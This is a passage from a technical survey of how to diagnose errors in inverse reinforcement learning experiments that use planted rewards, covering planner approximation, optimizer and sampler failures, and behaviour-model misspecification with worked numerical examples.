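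Eisenhauer also estimated the parameters with different planners and measured the error in the predicted choice probabilities. Each estimation began from the results of a simpler static model, where this error was 0.16. It fell to 0.10 with 200 simulated states and to 0.03 with all of them. However, the estimations with all states also searched much longer, evaluating the fitting criterion about 60,000 times on average, compared with 3,000 times with 200 states. The improvement from 0.10 to 0.03 therefore can't all be attributed to reduced approximation error.

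Britton and Waltmann examined how the approximation error affects a policy prediction. They estimated the parameters from simulated data and used them to predict the effect of a $500 tuition subsidy on time in school. They always predicted with the full solution, to keep the planner used for estimation separate from the one used for prediction. Under the planted parameters, the subsidy adds 1.46 years of school on average. The documentation of respy, an open-source package for these models, gives 1.45 for the exact solution.

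Estimating with the full solution gave a prediction of 1.54 years, and estimating with the 1994 method and 250 simulated states gave 1.06. The approximate method's average error is therefore the sum of +0.07 years, which remains with the full solution, and −0.47 years from the approximation. Its predictions also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46 years, compared with 0.04 for the full solution.

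An improved version that also simulated at most 250 states per period predicted 1.53 years, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It used the states that people in the data reached, spread its random draws more evenly, and skipped the regression when it became unstable. Choosing better states thus removed almost all the approximation error without increasing the number of states.

Even the full solution is limited by the accuracy of its simulated expectations. For the same computing time, the improved approximation was usually more accurate than the full solution, which matched its accuracy only when both ran for about a minute or more. An experimenter who treats a planner as an exact substitute should therefore check that its answers stop changing as the number of draws grows.

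### Exact substitutes in Q-learning

Some inference methods train their planner by reinforcement learning, and the planner then has several sources of error of its own. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, separated these sources for Q-learning, which estimates Q from sampled transitions. They borrowed the idea of unit testing from software engineering, where programmers test one part of a program at a time, and used exact substitutes, which they call oracles, to examine three possible problems:

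- Function approximation error arises when a neural network can't represent Q exactly.
- Sampling error arises because the algorithm learns from a limited number of transitions.
- Nonstationarity arises because Q appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so the target moves whenever the estimate changes.

Fu and colleagues checked, where they could, whether the trends they found with oracles also held for modern deep reinforcement learning. They found that large networks help stabilize learning in many ways. They also developed a sampling method that compensates for function approximation error and brought fair improvements on difficult control tasks.

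Their study concerns planning for a known reward, but its result about network size also matters for reward inference. If a larger network both represents Q better and trains more stably, enlarging it reduces approximation error and optimization error together. An experimenter who sees the inferred reward improve with a larger network still has to work out which reduction in error caused the improvement, for example by replacing the trained planner with value iteration in a small environment.

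### When the learner cannot act like the demonstrator

A limited class of policies raises a similar problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues studied learners that cannot reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, even though the class of rewards contains the true one. Their algorithm alternates between updating a reward and improving a policy. With unlimited demonstrations, they bound how much less true reward the learner collects than the demonstrator:

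gap ≤ H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(ln |R| / n)

H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the error of the policy search, n is the number of rounds, and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The quantity ε_Π measures how much the policy class limits improvement. It is the difference between the improvement available from a free choice of actions and that available from policies in the class, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. ε_Π is the largest such difference over all rewards and policies the algorithm might produce.

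Suppose H = 10, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.01, |R| = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The three terms are then 0.5, 1 and 0.26. A more accurate policy search shrinks the second term and more rounds shrink the third, but the first stays at 0.5. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this first term misspecification error, though it is closer to approximation error.

Experiments by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that the limits of the model class also affect how best to use the optimizer's budget. One task was a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with a barrier that blocked the demonstrator's route for the learner only. To save computation, some algorithms start each practice run from a state in the demonstrations. This works well if the learner can reach those states by itself, but practice beyond a barrier it cannot cross is wasted. Starting from other states that the learner could reach worked better. An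 experimenter who compares optimizers with an unrestricted learner might therefore choose one that does poorly with a restricted learner.

### Testing the optimizer with the planted reward

With ordinary data, the best fit is usually unknown, so a researcher cannot tell how far short of it the optimizer stopped. The planted reward provides a benchmark. Let L(θ) be the fitting loss on the recorded data, such as the average of −log q(a | s, θ). As before, θ* is the planted reward, θ̂ the best fit in the class, and θ̃ the returned reward. If the class contains θ*, then the best fit is at least as good as the planted reward:

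L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*)

If the planted reward also fits better than the returned one, then

L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*) < L(θ̃)

The optimizer has therefore missed the best fit by at least L(θ̃) − L(θ*). If the returned reward fits at least as well as the planted one, even a perfect optimizer need not return the planted reward. The main fault then lies in the sample, the behaviour model, the planner or a lack of identifiability.

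The test never wrongly accuses the optimizer, but it can miss a failure. In the two-action example, the planted reward is 2, the demonstrator picked the better action 78 times in 100, and the optimizer stopped at 0.9. Without the cap on the reward class, the losses are:

| Reward | Loss with the correct β of 0.5 | Loss with the wrong β of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reward, 2 | 0.533 | 0.567 |
| Returned reward, 0.9 | 0.592 | 0.539 |
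| Best fit | 0.527 | 0.527 |

With the correct β, the planted reward fits better than the returned one, so the test detects that the optimizer stopped early. With the wrong β, the planted reward fits worse, so the same returned reward passes the test, even though the best fit has a lower loss and the optimizer did stop early. The test is therefore most sensitive when the behaviour model is correct.

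Even then, it misses small failures. In large samples with a correct behaviour model, the planted reward's loss exceeds the minimum by about d/(2n) on average, where d is the number of reward parameters and n is the number of recorded choices. For 100 choices and one parameter, this is 0.005. If the optimizer stops at a loss above the minimum by less than this, it usually passes, but the error is also small compared with the effect of having a finite sample.

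The test result also depends on the planner used to compute the losses. Eisenhauer varied one planted parameter, a tuition cost, in steps of $100 and computed the fitting criterion at each value. The criterion was lowest at the planted value with the exact solution, but $100 below the planted value with the approximate one. An optimizer that returned this wrong value would pass the test if the losses came from the approximate planner. It should pass, because the planner caused the error.

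If the planted reward lies outside the model class, the optimizer could not have returned it, so a better fit than the inferred reward's is not evidence against the optimizer. When a method adds a penalty or a prior to the loss, the comparison must include that term too, because the optimizer minimizes the sum.

### Restarts and starting from the planted reward

An optimizer can stop in the wrong place because it ran out of time or because it reached a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a better solution exists further away. A longer run helps with the first problem. Britton and Waltmann ran their optimizer for 15 steps and found that more steps barely changed the estimates. This is a sensible check on the budget, but it can't rule out a local minimum, because the estimates would stop changing there too.

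Restarting from random points can help with local minima. If each start has a 20% chance of leading to the best solution, ten starts all miss it 11% of the time and twenty all miss it 1% of the time. In practice, the researcher doesn't know this chance. If all the runs agree, they may have found the best solution, or they may all have missed one that is hard to reach. The researcher should also keep the run with the lowest loss rather than the one closest to the planted reward, because the method isn't supposed to have access to the planted reward.

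In a planted-reward experiment, one more start is available: the planted reward itself. What the optimizer does from there helps to identify the problem:

- If it settles at a lower loss than the ordinary runs, they missed a better solution, and the error is at least partly optimization error.
- If it moves away and settles at the same wrong answer as the ordinary runs, the optimizer is probably not the cause.
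- If it settles at a different reward with the same loss, the data may not distinguish the two rewards.

Starting the optimizer at the planted values is useful for diagnosis but misleading as a measure of performance, because an optimizer that never moved would recover the planted reward perfectly. Britton and Waltmann avoided this start to prevent what they call "spuriously positive results". They took their starting values from simple models that a researcher might plausibly fit first. Those values would have predicted that the subsidy adds only 0.41 years of school.

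They also ran 30 estimations for each planner and dropped the six with the lowest likelihood, to guard against outliers and numerical problems. This rule is fair because it depends only on how well each run fit the data. However, the reported errors describe the planners better than they describe a typical single run, since some of the discarded runs may have been optimizer failures.

### Why maximum likelihood can be nonconvex

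If the fitting problem is convex, every local minimum is also a global one. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. With random transitions, the min-max IRL problem remains convex, but the maximum likelihood problem generally does not. The proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that the difference comes from how each method treats the randomness in the transitions.

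Set β to 1 and ignore discounting. Let V(s) be the best score available from state s, counting both reward and the bonus for varied choices. The probability that the Boltzmann model gives to an action satisfies

−log P(a | s) = V(s) − r(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the next states s′ that the action can lead to. Adding this up along a trajectory, with V = 0 at the end, gives

−Σ log P = V(s₁) − Σ r + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

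In the last sum, s′ is the state the demonstrator reached. The first two terms are the min-max loss. Each policy's score is a linear function of the reward, and V(s₁) is the highest of these scores. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and subtracting the recorded reward, which is also linear, keeps it convex.

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the next state was than the average. With deterministic transitions, the sum is zero, and both methods have the same convex loss. With random transitions, it is a difference between convex functions, which can curve upward or downward. The sum averages to zero over unlimited data but not over a finite sample.

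For example, suppose a demonstrator can stop or gamble. Half the gambles end with nothing. The other half lead to a room where the demonstrator can take a prize worth θ or leave it. If the record shows one gamble that ended with nothing, the maximum-likelihood loss is

log(1 + exp(−½ log(1 + exp(θ))))

As θ goes from very negative to very positive, this term falls from 0.69 to 0 and levels off at both ends, which a convex curve can't do. If every gamble led to the room, the record would also contain the second choice. For a demonstrator that took the prize, the terms for the two choices would then add up to log(2 + exp(θ)) − θ, which is convex.

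The failed gamble also pushes the two methods' estimates of θ in opposite directions. Under maximum likelihood, the decision to gamble is evidence that the demonstrator values the prize, so a higher θ fits better. The min-max loss depends on the reward collected, and the demonstrator collected none, so a lower θ fits better. With more trajectories, the lucky and unlucky gambles average out and the two estimates converge.

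This suggests a way to rule out local minima as a possible cause of error in a planted-reward experiment. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the loss has no flat direction, min-max IRL has a single solution, so a fully converged run gives θ̂ from any starting point. Maximum likelihood has the same guarantee if the environment has no random transitions. Neither guarantee extends to a reward that is a neural network, because the loss is then generally nonconvex in the network's weights.

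### How long a sampler has to run

Bayesian methods often use a sampler, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), instead of an optimizer. MCMC moves from one candidate reward to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. If the chain is too short, the sampling equivalent of optimization error can occur, where the samples reflect where the chain started or miss a group of plausible rewards.

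As an example of typical budgets, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 warm-up steps and then 200, 500 or 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and kept every other sample because neighbouring ones are similar. If the samples kept were independent, averaging 100 of them would estimate the posterior mean with a random error of about 10% of the posterior's standard deviation, and averaging 500 would reduce the error to about 4.5%. These errors are small, and the greater danger is that the chain never reached some region of plausible rewards, which this calculation doesn't cover.

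Faster methods avoid long chains by fitting a simple distribution to the posterior, which introduces some approximation error. The same 2025 paper reports that the uncertainty estimates of one such variational method were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request next. In their 2026 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared this older method and their own variational method with MCMC samples, which they treated as the true posterior. This isolates the error in computing the posterior, whereas a comparison with the planted reward alone would mix that error with the uncertainty that even an exact posterior has when there are few demonstrations.

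A planted reward also allows a check without a reference chain. If the experimenter draws the planted rewards from the method's own prior and gives the method the correct behaviour model, as in those gridworlds, an exact posterior's 90% intervals must contain the planted value in 90% of repeated experiments. If they contain it in only 70%, the posterior was computed incorrectly, because everything else is correct. With 100 independent grids, chance alone moves the observed figure by about 3 percentage points. A sampler that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also pass this check, so the experimenter also has to check that the posterior puts more probability near the planted reward than the prior does.

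*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes a planted test in which the sampler also had to infer the number of demonstrator types. With two planted types, it reached the correct number within about 250 sweeps through the data and had assigned every demonstration to the right type by the end of the 500-sweep run. The inferred rewards were still inaccurate, with an error in the reward weights of 1.355, compared with 1.194 for a baseline that fitted one reward to all demonstrators. These errors aren't directly comparable, because the baseline's single reward was compared only with the nearer of the two planted rewards.

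With three types, the sampler found the correct number in every run but often confused the types. Its grouping score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Trying four values of the setting that controls how readily the method creates new groups did not help. Starting a chain from the planted grouping could narrow down the cause. If the chain stayed there and reached a much higher posterior probability than the ordinary chains, those chains had not run long enough. If it drifted to the same confused grouping, the demonstrations or the model would be a more likely cause.

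### Small tasks that isolate one fault

All these tests assume that the program carries out the method as its designers intended. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of small tasks to find cases where it doesn't, as well as weaknesses in the methods themselves. The demonstrations came from optimal agents, and for methods that learn from comparisons, the planted reward decided which behaviour was better. Each task tests one capability or one common fault:

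| Task | What the agent has to do | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a shortcut that may end in a large loss | Handling random transitions |
| EarlyTerm | Continue or end an episode in which every step has the same reward | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid despite irrelevant random inputs | Selecting relevant features |
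| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row to receive any reward | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Decide which half of a long list has the larger sum | High-dimensional inputs |
| InitShift | Act from a starting point the demonstrator never used | Change of circumstances |
| ProcGoal | Reach a random goal in a large grid | Generalizing to new states |
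| Sort | Put a list of numbers in order | Learning a simple algorithm |

EarlyTerm shows why isolation helps. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should continue as long as possible. In the other every step earns −1, so it should stop at once. Many programs wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero. The agent then continues if the inferred rewards are all positive and stops if they are all negative, regardless of what the demonstrator did.

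Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and rewards the agent for fooling it. Two implementations matched the demonstrator in the +1 version and did worse than random in the −1 version. The third succeeded in the −1 version and failed in the +1 version. An experimenter with only one version would have ranked the implementations differently depending on which version it was. A related method, adversarial IRL, came close to the demonstrator on Parabola in one implementation and did worse than random in another. Differences this large between implementations of the same method could easily be mistaken for approximation or optimization error.

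In one case on these tasks, the optimizer also affected the data. One method collects comparisons between examples of its current policy's behaviour, infers a reward from them, and trains the policy on that reward. If the policy reaches a good new state by chance, the inferred reward there is essentially random. If that reward is low, training steers the policy away from the state, and the method never receives the comparisons that would correct the mistake. The missing comparisons look like a shortage of data, but more rounds don't help once the policy has stopped exploring.

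Freire and colleagues tried three remedies, with 15 random seeds for each. Slowing down the policy's training helped modestly on Branching, where exploration matters most. Choosing a random action 10% of the time when collecting behaviour for comparison gave the most stable results, with scores similar to or well above the original's on every task. A bonus for visiting unusual states improved scores on Branching and LargestSum, but the agent did poorly in the larger environments, Parabola and ProcGoal, where Freire and colleagues suspect it explored too much.

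## Changing the behaviour model

An experimenter can vary misspecification error, the remaining component, in two ways. One is to keep the behaviour model fixed and change the demonstrator, for example by making it increasingly short-sighted while the method still assumes Boltzmann choices. The other is to keep the demonstrator fixed and change the model. The results can differ because changing the demonstrator also changes how much its behaviour reveals about the reward.

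### Why a clean measurement needs both designs

Suppose a demonstrator chooses ten times between a near reward of 1 and a far reward that is worth either 4 or 0, with equal prior probability. Discounting is negligible and β is 1. A far-sighted demonstrator takes the far reward 95% of the time if it is worth 4 and 27% of the time if it is worth 0. A myopic demonstrator cannot see that far, so it treats the far reward as 0 and takes that path 27% of the time in both cases. Averaged over the two planted rewards, the posterior log loss is:

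| Demonstrator | Method assumes far-sightedness | Method assumes myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Myopic | 8.3 | 0.69 |

If the experimenter keeps the far-sighted model but makes the demonstrator myopic, the loss rises from 0.01 to 8.3. Even the correct model has a loss of 0.69 here, the same as a method that ignored the data and kept the prior, because myopic behaviour carries no information about the far reward. Lost information therefore accounts for 0.68 of the rise, and misspecification for the other 7.6.

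The same split works in general when the experimenter draws the planted rewards from the method's prior. Let P(θ | D) be the posterior under the demonstrator's true decision rule and Q(θ | D) the posterior under the assumed model. Then

expected log loss of Q = H(θ | D) + E[KL(P(θ | D) ‖ Q(θ | D))]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the model is correct, and it depends only on the demonstrator. The second is what the wrong model adds, and it is never negative. To measure both, the experimenter has to run each demonstrator twice, once with its own decision rule as the model and once with the standard model.

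### Writing biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues ran this crossed design in 2021. They needed a range of biased demonstrators that they could simulate exactly, so they started from value iteration and changed one part of the calculation at a time:

| Bias | Change to value iteration |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Averages the action values, with more weight on better actions, instead of taking the maximum |
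| Illusion of control | Raises every transition probability to the power n and rescales, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescales, with ω positive for optimists |
| Prospect bias | Replaces a gain of x by log(1 + x) and a loss of x by −c log(1 + x) |
| Extremal | Values a path by its best moment instead of its total |
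| Myopic discount | Uses a smaller γ |
| Myopic value iteration | Stops after h rounds, so later rewards count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divides the sum of present reward and future value V by 1 + kV |

Each bias has a setting that controls its strength, and for most of them one value of the setting gives back the rational demonstrator.

In the 20 random environments, each action led to one of two randomly chosen states, and three of the ten states gave a reward when the agent left them. Trajectories had 3, 15 or 30 steps. Inference was exact over 64 candidate rewards, including the planted one, so only the limits of the data and the behaviour model could affect the log loss.

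### Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour

When Chan and colleagues gave the inference method the demonstrator's bias and its strength, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which inference worked better than with a rational demonstrator. The advantage grew with trajectory length. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the lowest log loss, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. This ranking compares the biases at their best settings, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

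This happens because a rational demonstrator often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with two rewards and some holes in the ice, the rational demonstrator always took the detour around a hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. A myopic demonstrator that planned five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, so its route showed which value the smaller reward had. An optimistic demonstrator walked past a hole towards the larger of two rewards, which revealed which one was larger, while the rational demonstrator moved away from the hole whichever was larger.

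Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the other gives zero. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so its policy carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes that action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so its policy identifies θ exactly.

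This proof applies to the exact policy, which an observer could learn only from unlimited data. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these two values apart, and a short record would look the same as a rational demonstrator's.

A simulated driving task gave similar results. The driver's goal was to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping its speed up, and it planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The Bayesian method used four candidate rewards that differed in the weight on speed. The researchers also ran CIOC, a maximum-likelihood method for continuous control, and measured the cosine similarity between its inferred weights and the planted ones.

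| Planning horizon | Posterior log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged similarly under all four rewards, and the loss stayed almost exactly at the prior's value of log 4, or 1.386. With shorter horizons, the driver left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. The losses at these shorter horizons match what we would expect if the four rewards produced only two distinguishable behaviours. If two rewards lead to overtaking and two to merging, the remaining uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693. If the split is three to one, it is ¾ log 3, or 0.824. It therefore seems that almost all one could infer from the short-horizon driver's behaviour was which of the two groups the reward belonged to.

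The results for CIOC are weaker evidence because Chan and colleagues started its optimizer at the planted weights. Horizon 5 also scores better than horizon 3 on return, which compares the resulting trajectory with the best one, but worse on cosine similarity.

### Ignoring a bias can be worse than ignoring the data

Chan and colleagues then gave the same biased behaviour to a method that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. In the random environments, inference became much worse, and in some cases the log loss exceeded 4.16, the value for a method that kept its uniform prior over the 64 rewards. Using the wrong model affected the log loss far more than differences in how informative the biases were. It also made inference much worse in the driving task.

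In the gridworld example, a demonstrator that sees at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the large one is out of sight. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do this only if the near reward were not much smaller than the far one, so the method infers that the two are similar in size. Each further trajectory adds more of the same misleading evidence. In the ten-choice example, the wrong model adds about 0.8 to the average log loss with every choice. Log loss has no upper limit, so with enough data any method that becomes confident in a wrong reward will do worse than the prior.

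A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often beat the Boltzmann assumption by a wide margin. Inference was also better than under the Boltzmann model when the method assumed the wrong kind of myopia, either a low discount factor for a demonstrator who stopped planning after h steps, or the reverse. However, Chan and colleagues say that a method needs a precise model to gain the extra information in biased behaviour, and not just avoid the damage to inference.

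In 2019, Shah and colleagues gained little from learning the demonstrator's biases and blamed their neural planner. Chan and colleagues measured how much there was to gain by using a perfect model of the bias, which no method could learn from data. The potential gain was large, which supports the view that the planner limited the earlier results, although Chan and colleagues also used much smaller environments.

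### Can a small model error cause a large reward error?

All behaviour models are somewhat wrong, so it matters whether the reward error shrinks as the model improves. In 2022, Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this. As before, p is the demonstrator's decision rule and q is the assumed model.

The discouraging result, their Theorem 2, applies to environments with continuous actions. For any model, any finite dataset and any small ε > 0, there is a demonstrator whose policy is within a KL divergence of ε from the model's in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error of the reward inferred for this demonstrator is more than half the largest possible in the reward class. This demonstrator also gives the recorded actions the highest probability density.

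The proof adds very narrow spikes to the demonstrator's policy, exactly at the recorded actions and only under the planted reward. In the example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and rewards with θ near 0 favour low actions while those with θ near 1 favour high ones. The planted θ is near 0, but a spike multiplies the policy's density by a billion in a tiny interval around one high action. If the record consists of that action, the method infers a θ near 1.

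With an interval 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's is at most about 0.01. The demonstrator would choose an action in the interval less than once in 1,000 choices, even though the density is highest there, so a record of only such actions is very unusual. With unlimited data, the spike would barely affect the fit, and the pseudo-true reward would be close to the planted one. In the chain of estimates, the error from such a record would therefore count as statistical, even though correcting the model would remove it without any change to the record. Hong and colleagues describe the construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice.

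Their encouraging result, Theorem 3, rules out such spikes by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that −log q(a | s, θ) curves upward in θ everywhere, with curvature of at least some c > 0. The size of the model error is the average KL divergence at the planted reward, over the states the demonstrator visits:

D = E[KL(p(· | s, θ*) ‖ q(· | s, θ*))]

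The theorem says that the expected squared reward error is at most 2D/c. With unlimited data, a short argument gives this bound:

1. The method returns the pseudo-true reward θ†, which minimizes the average KL divergence K(θ) from the demonstrator's policy to the model's.
2. Because K curves upward by at least c, its value at θ* is at least K(θ†) + (c/2)‖θ† − θ*‖².
3. K(θ†) cannot be negative, and K(θ*) is D. Therefore ‖θ† − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

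This argument requires log-concavity only for the model. The published proof also assumes it for the demonstrator, and one step treats actions drawn under the planted reward as if they were drawn under the inferred reward.

The bound on the squared error is linear in D, so the error itself may grow like the square root of D. The constant c can also be tiny, which makes the bound loose. In the two-action example, where the planted reward is 2 and the method assumes β = 1 instead of 0.5, D is 0.083 and the squared error is 1. If the reward class runs from 0 to 2, c is 0.105 and the bound is 1.6. If it runs from 0 to 10, c is 0.000045 and the bound is about 3,600, although the inferred reward is the same.

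Log-concavity can fail without an adversary. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it does not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in a small gridworld where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### An assumption that removes statistical error

For finite data, Hong and colleagues define θ* in their Assumption 1 as the unique reward that best fits the recorded dataset under the demonstrator's true decision rule. In a planted-reward experiment, this generally differs from the planted reward. For example, if the two-action demonstrator picks the better action 78 times in 100, the best fit with the correct β is 2.53 rather than the planted 2.

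By this definition, a method with the correct model has no error on any dataset, however small. The definition leaves out statistical error, which here is the 0.53 between 2.53 and 2. The wrong model returns 1.27, which is 1.27 away from θ* as Assumption 1 defines it but only 0.73 away from the planted reward. Theorem 3 therefore covers the effect of changing the model on a given dataset, and an experimenter who wants a bound on the total error has to add the statistical error. With unlimited data, the two definitions agree if the demonstrator's behaviour identifies the reward.

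### Sweeping the size of a bias

Hong and colleagues derive bounds on D for two specific biases. If the demonstrator is wrong about the transition probabilities by at most Δ, summed over next states, then

D ≤ 2|A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. If it uses a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ, then

D ≤ 2|A| R |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

In the paper's gridworlds, with five actions, rewards up to 4 and γ = 0.98, the first bound allows D to reach 1,000 when Δ is only 0.01. These formulas show that D goes to zero as the bias does, but they don't predict how large D will be, so simulations are needed to measure it.

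The simulations start with a demonstrator that follows the model exactly and make it gradually more biased. They use 8 × 4 gridworlds with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves go astray 30% of the time. One series of demonstrators underestimated this risk and took dangerous routes to the goal, and another used too low a discount factor and preferred the waypoint. In all three layouts, a small divergence between demonstrator and model went with a small error in the inferred goal reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In one layout, the same mistake about the transitions caused a much larger reward error than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence. The change in behaviour was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the mistake.

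The second task was a modified Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. One series of demonstrators was wrong about how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. For each bias level, the team drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations. The pattern was the same as in the gridworlds. It also held when the team reversed the design by fixing a policy fitted to human players and moving the model towards it.

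These sweeps change only the demonstrator, so some of the error could have arisen because its behaviour revealed less about the reward. This is not a serious problem in the gridworlds, because the exact state distributions stand in for unlimited data and the goal reward is the only unknown. Inference with a correct behaviour model would recover the goal reward from any of the biased demonstrators, unless the bias were so strong that the goal no longer affected behaviour.

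The narrow reward classes are a greater limitation. The method could return only goal rewards between 1 and 4, so with a planted value of 3 the error could not exceed 2. In Lunar Lander, it could not exceed 1. The sweeps show that the error rises gradually within these limits, but they don't cover rewards with many parameters, where a small change in behaviour could shift the inferred reward a long way in a direction with little curvature.

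This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Chan and colleagues. Their demonstrators were often far from the Boltzmann model, whereas the encouraging result concerns demonstrators close to it. In the ten-choice example with a far reward worth 4, D is 1.66, which is 20 times its value in the two-action example, so Theorem 3 allows a large error. The error measures also differ, because a bounded reward class limits the parameter error but not the log loss.

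### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's bias can also change as it learns. In another Lunar Lander series, Hong and colleagues stopped the demonstrator's training early, at different fractions of the near-optimal policy's training. The inference method assumed that the demonstrator followed the near-optimal policy. Again, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the two policies.

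These demonstrators were all novices whose policies stayed the same throughout the record, but a demonstrator who improves during the recording presents another problem. Suppose the two-action demonstrator, with a planted reward of 2, has β = 0.5 for the first half of its choices and 1.5 for the second half. It picks the better action 73% and then 95% of the time, or 84% overall. A method that assumes β = 1 throughout uses the correct average β, but it returns a reward of 1.67 even with unlimited data, because each equal increase in β improves the choices by less than the last. The method would return 1 if fitted to the first half alone and 3 if fitted to the second half alone.

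An experimenter can therefore detect this kind of error by splitting the record by time. A change in the estimate from early to late data is evidence against a fixed decision rule, though a change in the reward itself would produce the same pattern. In a planted-reward experiment, the experimenter knows that the reward did not change.

### When a wrong model does no harm

The kind of model error matters as well as its size. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analysed the three most common behaviour models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximization, in which the demonstrator earns a bonus for varied choices. For each model, they derived exactly how the demonstrator's policy can differ from it before the model leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. They also provided tools for deriving such conditions for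 new models.

Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour under the planted reward is exactly what the model predicts for some other reward. With unlimited data, the method will return that other reward. If the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, an agent that maximizes the returned reward will do just as well as one that maximizes the planted reward, so the wrong model is harmless by that standard.

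A wrong β passes this test however large the mistake, because it only rescales the inferred reward. For the same reward, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 can behave very differently from what a model with β = 10 predicts, which makes D large. Theorem 3 then allows a large error, and the parameter distance is large, but the ranking of policies doesn't change.

A method that assumes the wrong discount factor can fail the test. Suppose the demonstrator can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 1.5. The demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5, while the method and the environment use 0.9, and β is 1 for both the demonstrator and the method. The demonstrator values the later reward at 0.75, so the method infers that the reward is 0.83, because 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75. An agent that acts on this estimate takes 1 now, although waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

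Even a slight error in the discount factor reverses some ranking. If the demonstrator discounts by 0.89 and the later reward is 1.115, the method infers 1.103, and the agent again takes 1 now when it should wait. Waiting would have been worth 1.0035, so the agent loses only 0.0035. This is a failure by a yes-or-no criterion but a negligible error by a measure of distance or regret. The two outlooks are therefore compatible. Small model errors can change which policy ranks first, but here, in the environment that produced the data, they do so only when the policies are almost equally good. An experimenter who reports that a method is or isn't robust has to say which standard the claim uses.

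### The limits of treating a wrong β as a rescaling

The argument that a wrong β is harmless assumes that the whole reward can be rescaled. The gridworlds of Hong and colleagues prevent this by fixing the waypoint's reward at 1 to remove the ambiguity in scale, so a wrong β can do harm. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 0.5 chooses directly between a goal worth 3 and the waypoint. Its log-odds of choosing the goal are 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A method that assumes β = 1 infers a goal reward of 2. The goal is still better than the waypoint, but if there is only a 45% chance of reaching it and failure pays nothing, the attempt is worth 1.35 under the planted reward and 0.9 under the inferred one. An agent using the inferred reward therefore chooses the waypoint, even though attempting the goal is better under the planted reward.

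The scale can also matter when the reward class allows rescaling. Villin and colleagues evaluate a policy by its reward plus a bonus for varied choices, so a reward with the wrong scale leads to the wrong balance between the two. They show that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in β. In the two-action example, assuming β = 1 when the demonstrator's β is 0.5 gives a loss of 0.083 per choice. If the demonstrator's β is 0.75, which halves the mismatch, the loss falls to 0.017.

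The paper's guarantee for new environments covers only very small mismatches. It requires the distance between the planted and the rescaled reward to be at most 1/R, where R is β times the largest feature size times H(H + 1), and H is the length of a trajectory. Its experiments use β = 20, features of size at most 1 and H = 100, which makes R 202,000. If the identifiable part of the planted reward has length 1, the assumed β can be wrong by at most about five parts in a million. The rescaling is exact for much larger errors, but the proof doesn't show how well the reward transfers in those cases.

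### Options the demonstrator did not have

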